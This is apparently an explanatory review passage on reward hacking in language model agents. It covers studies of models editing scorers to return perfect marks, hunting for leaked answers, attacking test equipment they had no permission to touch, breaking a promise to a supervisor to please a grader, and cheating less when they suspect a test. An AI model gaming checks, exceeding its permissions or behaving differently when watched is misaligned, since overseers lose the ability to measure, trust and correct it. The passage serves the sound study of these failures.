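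Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of the 2017 games. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal or the rewards. In the tomato game, GPT-5-mini's visible score averaged 13.3, while its true score, which counts only tomatoes it actually watered, averaged 3.4. One version of Qwen3-235B averaged 5.0 on both. The highest possible visible score was about 55, so a model trying to raise its score could have done much better than GPT-5-mini, even though GPT-5-mini's gap looks like input tampering.

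All four models did well in the whisky game. This is weak evidence of which decision rule they follow, because the visible score in that game is also the true score, and an agent following either rule has reason to avoid becoming erratic. In another game, the models took the same forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they didn't seem to be adjusting to the prospect of punishment.

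A good score could also be misleading. Another version of Qwen3 got nearly full marks for not resisting shutdown, because it wrongly treated the shutdown square as something to collect.

### Tampering by frontier models

The most direct evidence of a leading model altering its own score comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's 2026 system card, the model twice changed the scoring system during tests of dangerous capabilities so that it always returned a perfect score, as the chess player's "return 1" would. These cases show that a frontier model can do this, but they don't establish how often it would.

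Models more often search for the answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that this is a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments where answers did leak, not a sign of intelligence. The result fits Turner's account, since the models kept a habit that had earned reward before, even though it could earn none here. It would also fit a model that was pursuing reward and hadn't detected that the answers were unavailable.

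OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test with very difficult security problems. OpenAI planted another route to the answer in the surrounding test equipment, which the models had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI had penalised Astra for cheating on other tasks during training, and the effect seems to have carried over to this test. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

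When a model steals an answer, the grader still works normally. It marks the correct answer as correct, but the mark no longer measures the model's ability to solve the problem. In the terms used here, only the Mythos Preview cases clearly involve tampering with the evaluator.

### Following the grader

None of these tests shows what a model was trying to achieve. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded in three steps:

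1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the automatic grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles they used.

In both worlds, a copy follows the preference of whomever it serves, its users or the grader. The two preferences have to conflict, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users shared it. The researchers put the information in documents instead of the prompt because a model might recognise a preference stated there as a test.

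To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. As the run progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferred style rather than that of users or leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

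In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
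|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late stage, the model followed the grader in both columns. In the second column, it was honest 91% of the time, but its honesty also went against what its developer supposedly wanted.

Unlike Llama's inflated grades, this behaviour depends on a belief about how an evaluator will respond, which brings it closer to a decision rule that maximises expected reward. But the model doesn't interfere with the grader, so the result doesn't meet Turner's condition for a refutation. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues high marks as an end from one that pursues them as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

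The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The documents may also have had side effects. At the early stage, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its previous level, perhaps by making honesty more prominent.

A second result counts against the view that cheating is only a narrow habit. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks in which cheating earned reward. Learning to cheat increased the effect of the grader's preference on which kind of loop the models chose. Averaged over conflicts between the grader and other authorities, that effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. If the models had learned only a few tricks, there would be no reason for the grader's preference between loops to matter more.

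The evidence that Højmark and colleagues collect on released models is less direct. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been helping the model score well. This is what we would expect from Demski's argument, though a model can use a prediction of the grader without making high marks its goal.

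### Models that know about the test

A low rate of cheating is hard to interpret if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 took into account whether someone might be checking, which Fable 5.1 mostly did not.

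In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

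Apollo Research had similar doubts about GPT-6 Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in tests at maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning about half the time. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI has some evidence that the improvement is real. It replayed past programming tasks with both models and excluded those in which either model mentioned a test in its reasoning. On the rest, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning about grading and monitoring increased slightly during training, by amounts that varied between datasets.

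A model's written reasoning shows only the awareness it puts into words, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues compared models' behaviour under different beliefs. They are unsure how long their method will work, because a model that noticed someone had implanted a belief about its grader could hide how it would otherwise have acted on that belief.
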